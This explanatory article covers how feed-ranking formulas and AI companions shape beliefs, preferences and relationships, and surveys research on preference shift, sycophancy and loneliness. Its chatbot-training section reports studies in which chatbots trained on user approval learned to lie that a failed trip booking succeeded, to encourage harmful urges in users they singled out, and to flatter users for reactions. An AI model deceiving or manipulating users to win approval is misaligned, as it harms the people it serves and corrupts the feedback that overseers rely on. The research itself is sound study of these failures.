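# How recommender systems and AI companions shape beliefs, preferences and relationships

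## How feeds and chatbots came to influence people

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether a company built it for that purpose or it is a general assistant such as ChatGPT. People used to pick up their opinions, tastes and attachments mostly from parents, peers and, more recently, broadcasters. Software now plays some of that role. It selects much of what people see, and many people also talk to it. Researchers disagree about how much this changes people.

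Recommender systems became widespread before chatbots did, although chatbots were invented first. In the mid-1990s researchers wrote programs that predicted which messages a reader would like on Usenet, an early network of discussion boards, using the ratings of readers with similar tastes. Online shops soon adopted the method. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, and in 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people watched for longer over those they only clicked on. By the late 2010s TikTok could fill a feed with strangers' videos for a user who followed nobody. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot, ELIZA, imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions, and some users confided in it. Replika, a companion app, opened to the public in 2017. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made fluent conversation on almost any subject available at any hour.

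### Beliefs, wants and bonds

"Influence" can mean a change in a person's beliefs, preferences or attachments. Someone who watches a series of videos about vaccines may form new beliefs, true or false. Someone who watches a series about running may start wanting to enter a marathon. This is a preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by what a system shows or says to them. It is harder to establish than a change of belief, because a feed that gets better at finding what a person already liked can produce the same clicks as a feed that alters their taste. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may form a bond with it, so that they look forward to talking to it and would miss it. Each of these changes can happen without the others. For example, a person can be fond of a chatbot but ignore what it says about politics.

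"Displacement", the replacement of other people by a machine, is just as vague. Often it means lost time, when someone spends an hour with a chatbot that they would otherwise have spent with a friend, rather than watching television. It can also mean lost influence. A woman deciding whether to leave her job might see her friends as often as ever but ask a chatbot before she asks them, which gives them less say in her decision. Displacement can also mean that the substitute is of lower quality. A chatbot cannot drive anyone to hospital, and it never needs a favour in return. Whether that makes it a poor substitute depends on what it replaces, which is a good friend for some users and no company at all for others.

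Time diaries can show whether AI companions reduce the time people spend with each other, but not whose advice people follow or whether they are better off for it. Brookings, the Washington research institute, asks whether companions replace human relationships or complement them, and the answer may differ for time, advice and well-being.

### How a feed ranks posts

Most large platforms practise engagement optimisation, which means they rank posts, or train the system that ranks them, to increase measured use such as clicks, watch time, replies or return visits. The social network X, formerly Twitter, published the ranking code for its "For You" feed in August 2026, which gives an unusually clear view of how this works. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, wanted outsiders to audit and criticise the code, as Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub*.

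When someone opens the app, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A neural network, which X adapted from its Grok language model, then estimates how likely this particular viewer is to respond to each post in each of about sixty ways. They include liking it, replying, copying the link, following the author, muting and reporting. The network also estimates how many seconds the viewer will spend looking. The software multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

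score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

The network learns the probabilities from past behaviour. The weights are settings in a file that X's staff can change. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's walkthrough of the code, describes a version in which a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a copied link 20.

In an example with invented probabilities, a viewer has a 20% chance of liking a photograph of a dog, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.1% chance of tapping "not interested", which had a weight of −43.2 in August. The photograph scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.04, or about 0.11. The same viewer has a 5% chance of liking a provocative remark about politics, a 6% chance of replying to it and a 0.3% chance of tapping "not interested". The remark scores 0.03 + 0.30 − 0.13, or about 0.20, so it ranks above the photograph.

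The software applies each weight to the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action, not to the number of people who have taken it. Users were therefore wrong to calculate that one report, weighted at −234, cancels 468 likes, weighted at 0.5 each. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the chance of a viewer reporting a post is usually tiny, so reports need a large weight to affect the score at all.

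The software then adjusts the summed scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and posts from strangers keep 75%. The software also removes some of the posts that resemble one another, sorts those that remain, selects 50 and, after further checks, shows about 35.

The platform logs how the viewer responds to posts. Recent actions affect the next predictions, so an evening of replying to political posts can bring more of them the same night. Over a longer period, engineers retrain the network on the accumulated logs, which contain responses only to posts the system selected. Almost everything in the sum is something the viewer might do inside the app, and "not interested" and "report" come closest to measuring regret.

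The way a feed optimises for engagement can change. When Twitter first published its formula, in March 2023, a like counted for half as much as a retweet and a reply for 27 times as much, according to a reading relayed by CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, compared with ten in August 2026. The weights have changed again since then. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the December 2026 code by Peter Mick, an X user, puts a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72. Mick also found labels for posts that solicit replies. X says that a post with that label gets no credit for the replies it is likely to attract, though Mick could not confirm that the change was live. An experiment on X's feed in 2023 therefore tested a different system from the one people use now.

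### How a chatbot is tuned

A chatbot composes something new for each user instead of picking among things that people have already made, as a feed does. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes the model fluent and knowledgeable but does not teach it to behave like an assistant, so they then tune it on human ratings.

The usual method starts with pairs. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a paid rater marks the better one. From many thousands of such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give any reply a score, r. They adjust it until the gap between two scores matches how often raters prefer one reply to the other:

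probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean that raters are equally likely to choose either reply, and a one-point lead for A means that about 73% of raters would choose A. The developers then use the reward model to score the chatbot's replies and train the chatbot to write replies that score well. Many developers now also use ratings from other AI models, or tasks, such as mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check.

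The rater judges a single reply, usually within minutes, and cannot know whether a hundred comforting replies in a row will have done the user any good three months later. If raters tend to like agreement, tuning will produce more of it. The result is called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. This can happen without anybody trying to keep users hooked. A company that also tunes on return visits or length of conversation is optimising for engagement as well.

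Companion products add more software around the model. *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (Axios, 2026) names Replika, Character.AI, Candy.AI and Nomi.AI as apps built for relationships, with conversation, role-play and emotional continuity. A persona is often just a written description of a character, which the software gives the model before every exchange. For memory, the software saves facts from earlier conversations and adds the relevant ones to the model's input, so the chatbot can ask how a job interview went. Some products also send unprompted messages. A timer triggers the model to write a greeting, which appears on the user's phone like a text from a friend. Developers can also tune the chatbot towards relationship-seeking behaviour, which invites a bond through claimed feelings, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. A UK trial has deliberately varied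 this behaviour.

People can keep a bond with an AI companion across more than one product. Sara Megan Kay, whom Axios interviewed, met her companion "husband", Jack, on Replika in 2021 and now also talks to him through other AI tools. "We're lonely, not stupid," she said of people who choose AI for company.

### How many people use AI companions

The newest figures for young people come from a survey that Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published on 17 November 2026. It covered 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, including the United States, Germany, Japan and Brazil. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had a close friend they saw in person.

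Both headline numbers need some care. The 33% describes a use of AI, although news reports presented it as the share who "have" an AI companion. It can include both someone who confides in a chatbot every night and someone who tried it once. The 93% is a median across countries, and a close friendship is not always a strong one. Only 41% rated theirs high for support and closeness, according to the Russian newspaper Век, in *Исследование* (2026). Gallup also used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries, as the local news site FingerLakes1 notes in *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026). Such samples tend to miss young people who are seldom online, so the 33% may be somewhat high.

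Other surveys give figures from 8% to more than 70%, mostly because they count different things. The highest comes from a 2025 survey of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit. More than seven in ten had used an AI companion at least once, The Star reported in *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (2025). Common Sense defined companions by the type of product, as tools that take on a persona or character, distinct from general chatbots, according to HomeWord, a family-advice site. It counted anyone who used one a few times a month as a regular user, and over half the teenagers qualified. But 46% said they used the bots mainly as tools, and only about a third used them for friendship, romance, emotional support, role-play or conversation practice. Counting only those purposes gives a figure close to Gallup's. A survey in 11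 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, also found that more than a third of adolescents and young adults say they have an AI companion, Crossmap News reported in *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

Two surveys of American adults from May 2026 show how much the wording of the question matters. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research group at Elon University, included general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude and found that 27% of adults who use the internet had social interactions with them. It counted uses ranging from amusement to company when lonely. Verasight, in *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), asked only about companion apps, yet found that 35% had used one. That figure includes anyone who had *ever* used one, and 10% had done so exactly once. Some respondents may also have counted ChatGPT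 as a companion app. Only 8% called themselves frequent users, and this figure is the most relevant to whether AI companions displace friendships, since trying an app once is unlikely to make anyone lose a friend.

Among Americans who had taken personal or emotional matters to a chatbot, nearly a third considered the one they used most to be a friend and a little more than half did not, Newsday reports. Chatbots can also influence people who don't see them as friends. In Elon University's survey, 67% of companion users had used the chatbot for health and lifestyle advice, 41% for help with money and 11% to explore how to vote.

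### How researchers tell cause from coincidence

Gallup found that young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier than those who did not. The chatbots may have made them lonely, lonely people may have sought out chatbots, or something else, such as a move to a new town, may have led to both. Gault quotes the researchers warning that a one-time survey cannot show which explanation is correct.

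A panel study surveys the same people more than once, without assigning them to treatments. If people who are lonely in March use AI companions more by September, but people who use companions in March are no lonelier by September, then loneliness probably came first. Panels can run for years and follow people in their ordinary lives, but events between surveys can distort the results. For example, a break-up in June can make someone lonely and also lead them to use a chatbot, so loneliness and chatbot use rise together even though neither caused the other.

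A randomised experiment deals with this problem by assigning people to groups by chance. Researchers might toss a coin for each of a thousand volunteers and ask those who get heads to use a companion every day for a month. Break-ups, shyness and recent moves to a new town will be about equally common in both groups, so a difference at the end that is too large to be luck must come from the assignment. But most experiments last only weeks, and people asked to use a chatbot may differ from people who seek one out. An experiment on individuals can also miss changes in a whole community. For example, a teenager whose friends all stay at home with their phones loses their company in either group.

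To compare results across studies, researchers divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people differ on the outcome. For example, men's heights within one country have an SD of about 7 centimetres, so an effect of 0.1 SD would make men 7 millimetres taller, a difference that would be hard to notice from across a room. On a loneliness scale, the same effect would move a person from the middle to a score higher than about 54% of the others.

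A small average effect can still matter. If everyone moved up by 0.1 SD, the share of people more than two SDs above the old average would rise from about 2.3% to 2.9%, an increase of about a quarter. The same average effect could also come from one person in ten moving by a full SD while the rest stayed the same. Small effects are also easy to miss, because an experiment needs nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting 0.1 SD by the usual statistical standard. An effect of that size may well exist even if a trial with 100 people in each group finds no significant effect.

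## The case that engagement-driven systems change what people want

A feed can raise engagement by finding more of what people already like. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that it can also change what they like. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that algorithms with a long-term objective such as clicks will learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably. It is easier to show predictable users something they will click on. Russell has also suggested that people with extreme political views are especially predictable, and he thinks this manipulation may be adding to polarisation in many countries.

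Nobody at the company has to intend this. Trial-and-error training keeps whatever raised the score, and changing the user is one way to raise it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general reason why changing users might raise engagement. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. A system rewarded for engagement over months therefore gains by moving users towards these preferences.

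### Where the incentive enters

Researchers usually state the argument in terms of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe how a feed fits this framework. The *state*, s, is the user at a given moment, including their preferences and history with the app. The *action*, a, is the item the system recommends. The *reward*, r, is the user's response, such as a click. A *transition rule* gives the probability of each possible next state, s′, after a user in state s sees item a.

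The system's goal is to maximise a discounted sum of engagement:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. If γ is 0.9, a click ten steps from now counts for about 35% of a click now. The value of showing item a to a user in state s is then:

value(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected best value from s′ onwards)

The incentive to change people comes from the last term, because the next state, s′, includes the user's preferences. An item that makes those preferences easier to satisfy raises the last term, so it can be recommended over one the user is more likely to click today. A click adds the same amount to the sum whether it comes from an old taste or a new one. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still count as performing well, as long as the person stayed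 engaged.

The incentive disappears if γ is 0, because the last term vanishes, or if people's preferences do not respond to what they see. The system also needs enough data to learn how its recommendations affect later engagement. According to Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh found in simulation that even a simple learning program tampered with users' preferences when exposure to opposing views made those users more polarised.

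### A worked example

In a hypothetical feed with two kinds of post, a user clicks on news with probability 0.5, however often it appears. The probability that they click on outrage starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.02 with each exposure, up to 0.9. The system can show only news or only outrage.

| Number of posts | Expected clicks from news | Expected clicks from outrage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
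| 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 35.7 |

Over ten posts, the chance of a click on outrage rises from 0.30 to 0.48. The average is 0.39, so outrage gets an expected 3.9 clicks, and news is the better choice. Over 21 posts, the two get the same expected number of clicks. Over 50 posts, outrage gets an expected 35.7 clicks, with 18.6 from the first 31 posts, while the probability rises to its maximum, and 17.1 from the remaining 19.

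A user with fixed tastes would have clicked on 15 of those 50 outrage posts. The other 20.7 clicks come from the change in the user, who preferred news at the start and now clicks on nine in ten outrage posts. A system that maximises clicks over 50 posts will therefore show outrage from the start, even though news would get more clicks at first.

Discounting gives the same result in a smoother form. If the feed runs indefinitely, a system with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 keeps showing news, while one with γ = 0.95 switches to outrage. The threshold is about 0.915. A fairly small change in how heavily an engineer weights the future can determine whether changing the user is the better strategy for the system, although the numbers are invented and real tastes may change much more slowly.

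### How tastes can shift without any incentive

A system that maximizes only the chance of the next click would show this user news every time, because that chance is 0.5 for news and 0.3 for outrage. But such a system can still shift preferences. Suppose another user starts with a 0.52 chance of clicking on outrage. The system shows them outrage because it is slightly more likely than news to get a click, and after 19 exposures the probability has reached 0.9, even though the system never took the effect on the user's tastes into account.

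Chance can start the same process. Recommenders often show a few items at random to learn what people like. In the original example, 11 chance exposures would raise the probability for outrage to 0.52, and the one-step system would show outrage from then on.

Companies can also reintroduce the longer horizon without noticing. They commonly choose between two versions of a system with an A/B test, a randomised experiment on their own users. The version that shows news will win a test that lasts only ten posts per user, but the version that shows outrage will win one that lasts 50. Engineers who then keep the outrage version have selected for preference change, even though neither version plans ahead.

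Dean and Morgenstern study this kind of drift mathematically. They represent a user's preferences, p, and each item, q, as arrows of length 1. The product p·q measures how much the user likes the item. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when the user is indifferent and −1 when the arrows point in opposite directions. After the user consumes an item, their preferences become:

new p = p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

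Here η sets how impressionable the user is. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, and move further when they feel more strongly. With η at 0.1, a user who starts with a liking of 0.5 for an item reaches 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty.

Under this rule, a system can earn high ratings just by finding something the user mildly likes and showing it repeatedly. If there are fewer items than users, people with similar tastes converge on the same nearby item and lose their differences, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". They also show that the system can avoid this by mixing items. For someone whose tastes lie between jazz and folk, it can choose from both at random, in proportions that balance their effects on that person's tastes. Repeating only the closest item would make the person's tastes drift towards it. The method needs a varied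 catalogue, and the mathematical guarantee assumes that users become less impressionable over time.

The model does not account for boredom, though Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly tire of recommendations that are too alike, which pushes their tastes in the opposite direction. If each outrage post *lowered* the chance of a click on the next one, a system that maximised long-term clicks would limit how many it showed. So the same objective can favour either obsession or variety, depending on how people respond to repetition.

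### Estimating and penalising the shifts

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies forecast these responses before they release a new recommender. Preferences can't be observed directly, so the forecast has to start from users' choices. The researchers assume that a user picks an item x from those on offer with a probability proportional to e^(β u·x), where u is the user's current preferences, u·x is how much they value the item, and β measures how consistently they choose what they value most.

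They then train a neural network on logs of what earlier systems showed each user and what the user chose. The network estimates a user's preferences from their history, and training adjusts it so that these estimates make the user's actual next choice likely. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it pick some items, use the network to predict the user's choice, add that simulated choice to the history and repeat. They run this simulation many times to estimate how the new system would change people's tastes. The forecast's accuracy depends on the logs, which must come from a varied set of past systems for the network to predict responses to a feed that nobody has used yet.

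Instead of defining a bad shift, Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they more or less trust and treat large departures from them as a warning. One baseline is simply the preferences the user started with. Another is the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, which stands in for life without a recommender. They measure the departure with the items that the user chose under the new system:

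departure = sum over time of (value of the item under the new preferences − value of the same item under the safe preferences)

Suppose a feed leads a news reader to prefer outrage posts. She values those posts highly now but would have valued them little before, so the departure is large. If the feed had introduced her to a better newspaper, she would have valued it under either set of preferences, and the departure would be small. To penalise shifts during training, the researchers reward the system for recommending items the user would value under her starting preferences and the random-feed preferences, as well as her current ones.

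They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and all users began near the same point. They made users' choices less random in certain parts of the circle, so that a system could earn more engagement by moving users there. The table gives the average total over ten steps.

| System | Engagement | Value under starting preferences | Value under random-feed preferences |
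|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term system earned the most engagement but led users to choose items they would originally have found worthless. The one-step system pushed users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely prevented the shift in the long-term system. It worked nearly as well when the researchers trained the recommender on their estimated model of users instead of the true one, and a real company would only have the estimate.

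Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the long-term system lost about 30% and ended up with less engagement than the ordinary one-step system. A company that depends on advertising would probably not accept that loss voluntarily. The penalty also applies to welcome changes, so it would discourage a feed from leading someone to love opera. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, and the list cannot settle the ethical question of which changes are legitimate.

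### Evidence from real feeds

Almost all of this work is theory and simulation, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built their simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice.

There are reasons to doubt that changing what people want is the main thing feeds do. Outrage attracts clicks straight away, so a feed full of it may only reflect what people already respond to. Small changes in taste are also hard for software to learn from noisy data. If each exposure in the worked example raised the probability by 0.002 instead of 0.02, outrage would take 201 posts to break even, and the system would have to connect a click with something it did 200 posts earlier. X's published formula mostly adds up predicted responses to the post in question, which leaves little room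 for planning. However, Carroll and colleagues report that recommenders are increasingly trained for long-term outcomes, including in work by YouTube and Meta.

The most relevant field experiment tested a campaign to encourage users of a Chinese short-video platform to go to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) describe it in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. In spring 2022 the platform, which had over 400 million daily users, recorded 28 celebrities telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these videos slightly higher for a randomly chosen group of users, until each user had received one. In a comparison of 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 who had the ordinary feed, the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

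Luo and colleagues conclude that some users already liked celebrity videos, but the feed had rarely shown them any and so had no evidence of this taste. The reminders revealed it, and the feed then showed them more celebrity videos. The data also fit a mixed explanation, in which the extra videos then strengthened the taste. Time spent in the app would look much the same in both cases. Researchers could distinguish the two by later putting both groups on an identical feed and checking whether the people who had received the boost still sought out more celebrities. The effect is also surprisingly large, given that only 18% of the boosted group received a reminder at all, and I would want to see it replicated.

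Other field evidence supports only the weaker claim that recommendations change what people consume. People may play a song because it is in front of them, and go back to their old favourites when it is not. *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (2025) recounts that in the Music Lab experiment of 2006, people were far more likely to play songs that the site advertised early on its landing page, largely regardless of quality. Studies disagree about whether recommenders narrow people's habits. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) cites some findings that recommenders lead individuals to explore more while concentrating overall demand on the same items, and others that listening becomes less varied over time.

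### Engagement and what users say they want

A system that maximises clicks would serve people's wishes if clicks accurately reflected what they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

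Tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking expressed 0.47 SD more anger than the most recent ones and 0.24 SD more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Users liked the ranking's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 SD, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Milli and colleagues note that Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So, at least on politics, it held people's attention with posts they said they would rather not see.

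This study measured people at one point in time, so it does not show that the feed changed anyone's tastes. One result counts against the strongest version of Russell's argument. Many participants had presumably used ranked feeds for years, yet they still said they did not want the political posts that the ranking chose. If the feed had changed them, it had changed what they responded to more than what they endorsed. The feed may also have influenced whom they followed, in which case the comparison with recent tweets understates the feed's effect.

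Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by what that user said they wanted. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. Ranking by stated preferences can therefore make a feed more one-sided, although a larger pool of tweets might have included civil posts from opponents that users would have welcomed.

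More recent work supports the same conclusion. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that X's algorithm favours "ragebait", according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. In a two-month experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), researchers compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological one with a feed they designed to give less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Their feed cut exposure to toxic content and users enjoyed it just as much, which would be odd if people had come to want the toxic posts for their own sake.

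### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Training can push a chatbot towards saying whatever earns approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effect of training on approval from users instead of paid raters. They had a small Meta model that already had safety training talk to simulated users who gave a thumbs up or down, trained it on their ratings and repeated the cycle.

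Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot's tool for booking trips failed without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to claim that the trip was booked, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, users told the chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them to act on it. When only 2% of users gave such rewards, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, so a developer who relied on them could have missed the problem.

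Most of these tactics win approval without changing what the user wants. One setting comes closer to the formal argument, because the user was undecided about something harmful, such as trying a cigarette, and a user who went ahead and enjoyed it gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. It earned its reward by first changing the user, as the feed does with outrage in the worked example. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, since they wrote the simulated users to reward bad advice. More worryingly, they found that a small minority of such users may be enough for a chatbot to learn this behaviour.

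*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduces this targeting in a different training system. The paper contrasts it with the more common case in empathy training, where the chatbot cannot tell which users want validation. In theory, training then optimises for an average of the different kinds of user, so people who did not want flattery may get some too.

Chatbots also learn flattery from sources other than user feedback. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for chatbots to be optimised for well-being, treats OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign of what happens when developers pursue short-term approval. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through each stage of several fully open training pipelines and finds that it arises mainly while models are learning from ordinary text and example replies, before they learn from preferences. If so, a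 company's chatbot would still flatter users if the company stopped using thumbs-up data, though perhaps less.

Meta has trained chatbots on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict whether a user would give a reply from Meta's assistant a heart, the "Love" reaction, which only about one message in a thousand received. They then trained the chatbot with rewards for predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly", and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. With too much weight on hearts, it began to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which earned hearts without helping users.

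Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta project that aimed directly at engagement. Over 15 versions, Meta refined the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It used paid annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were, and predictions of whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how much each active user did with them.

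Each training step in that project scored a single reply, so training did not directly reward the chatbot for affecting users' later behavior. Meta, however, judged each version by a week of use, and this kind of selection can favor versions that change users, even if nobody plans it. Use may have risen simply because the conversation improved, since the characters also became much better at following instructions. Meta measured how much people used the chatbots but did not measure whether their preferences had changed.

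## The case that AI will take the place of other people

Most new versions of Meta's AI characters got people to use them more, which left less time for other things. One view is that this time will increasingly be taken from friends, partners and family. In its strongest form, the argument requires only that chatbots be easier to turn to than people, even if they are no better as company, often enough that human relationships get less time and practice. A related worry is that AI could also replace people in creating culture and passing it on, which societies have so far relied on people to do.

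### How a companion could crowd out friends

People have limited time, and a chatbot is most likely to reduce the time they spend with friends when it offers what friends would have, such as a chance to talk about a bad day. Someone who has already talked to a chatbot about their day has less reason to phone anyone.

A companion can also make relationships with people seem like more effort by comparison, because it answers at any hour and never needs a favour in return. Talayeh Aledavood, a lecturer at Aalto University in Finland, says in the university's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that this kind of support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships". She says people stop reaching out over time.

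Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man values an evening with a friend at 8 points and an evening alone at 1. The effort of arranging to meet and getting there takes away 3 points on a good day and 5 when he is tired. He goes out either way, because that leaves him with 5 points or 3, and staying in is worth only 1. Then he gets a companion app, and an evening with it is worth 4 points and takes no effort. He still goes out on good days, but when he is tired he stays in. He now sees less of his friend, even though he values his friend's company twice as highly as the chatbot's. If the friend then stops suggesting plans, each meeting takes more effort to arrange, and once that effort takes away more than 4 points on a good day, the man stays in then too.

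His opinion of his friend never changes in this example. But the comparison could lower it too, if he gets used to a listener who never interrupts and starts to find his friend hard work.

Constant agreement could also damage people's friendships. When friends quarrel, making up usually requires someone to admit their part in it and apologise. A chatbot that always takes the user's side removes a reason to do so. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, suggest that relationships without friction could leave people less able to handle compromise and conflict. They also note that loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to AI, so the process could reinforce itself. Someone who apologises less has more difficult friendships, which makes the chatbot more attractive.

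### What long-term Replika users wrote

Aledavood's remarks come from a study of Replika users. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in a Reddit forum. They then collected each person's posts across Reddit from the year before and the year after that person's first post in a Replika forum.

The researchers compared 1,984 of these users with three other groups: 5,849 people who posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 5,657 who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and 6,770 who posted about films or cute animals but not AI. To make the groups similar, they estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user from their earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress, and compared people with similar estimates. They then classified everyone's posts using software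 trained on posts from forums about loneliness, depression and suicide.

The table shows how Replika users' language differed from each group's. "n.s." marks differences that are not statistically significant.

| Language | Against chatbot users | Against voice-assistant users | Against people not posting about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% | +106% | +63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52% | +28% | +38% |
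| Depression | +6% | −5% (n.s.) | +15% |
| Anxiety | +2% (n.s.) | −20% | +10% (n.s.) |
| Focus on relationships | +10% | +13% | +13% |

The percentages for loneliness are large partly because lonely posts are rare. A second calculation compares each group's change from one year to the next. By this method, the share of lonely posts rose by about half a percentage point relative to the other groups, or roughly one extra post in 200. Signs of depression and stress also rose relative to all three groups by the same method.

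Most of the gap in loneliness arose because the comparison groups' scores fell by between 0.30 and 0.47, while the Replika users' score rose by only 0.03. Replika may have kept people from recovering from a difficult period. Or the matching may have paired people who had been lonely for years, and sought out Replika for that reason, with people who had one bad year and then recovered. Joining a Replika forum may also give people a new reason to write about loneliness and relationships. Yuan and colleagues write that their study cannot establish true causality, although the university's article calls it causal.

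The posts also provide little evidence about whether anyone withdrew from other people. Relative to how often they started threads, Replika users replied to others less than voice-assistant users did, but more than people who did not post about AI. The evidence that people stop reaching out comes mainly from interviews with 18 users of various companion apps. One of them no longer saw the need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put human contact first but kept ending up in bed chatting with the app.

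Other interviewees used companions to get closer to people. One man, whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, practised on a fictional character who resembled her. When another user had nobody around, the chatbot suggested finding more people to talk to. The best reply to the comparison argument is that some users have no friend to see. If the man in that argument's example had none, the app would raise his evening from 1 point to 4.

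### Do people seem harder work after a chatbot?

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 592 people described a personal problem and named someone they would normally discuss it with. They then discussed the problem with a chatbot that either affirmed their views or stayed neutral. Compared with the neutral group, those who got the affirming version expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand them (by 0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 SD). Both effects were slightly larger when the confidant was a friend or relative than in the full sample, which also included people who had named a romantic partner.

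A longer experiment assigned 1,364 American adults to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the affirming chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social contact than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

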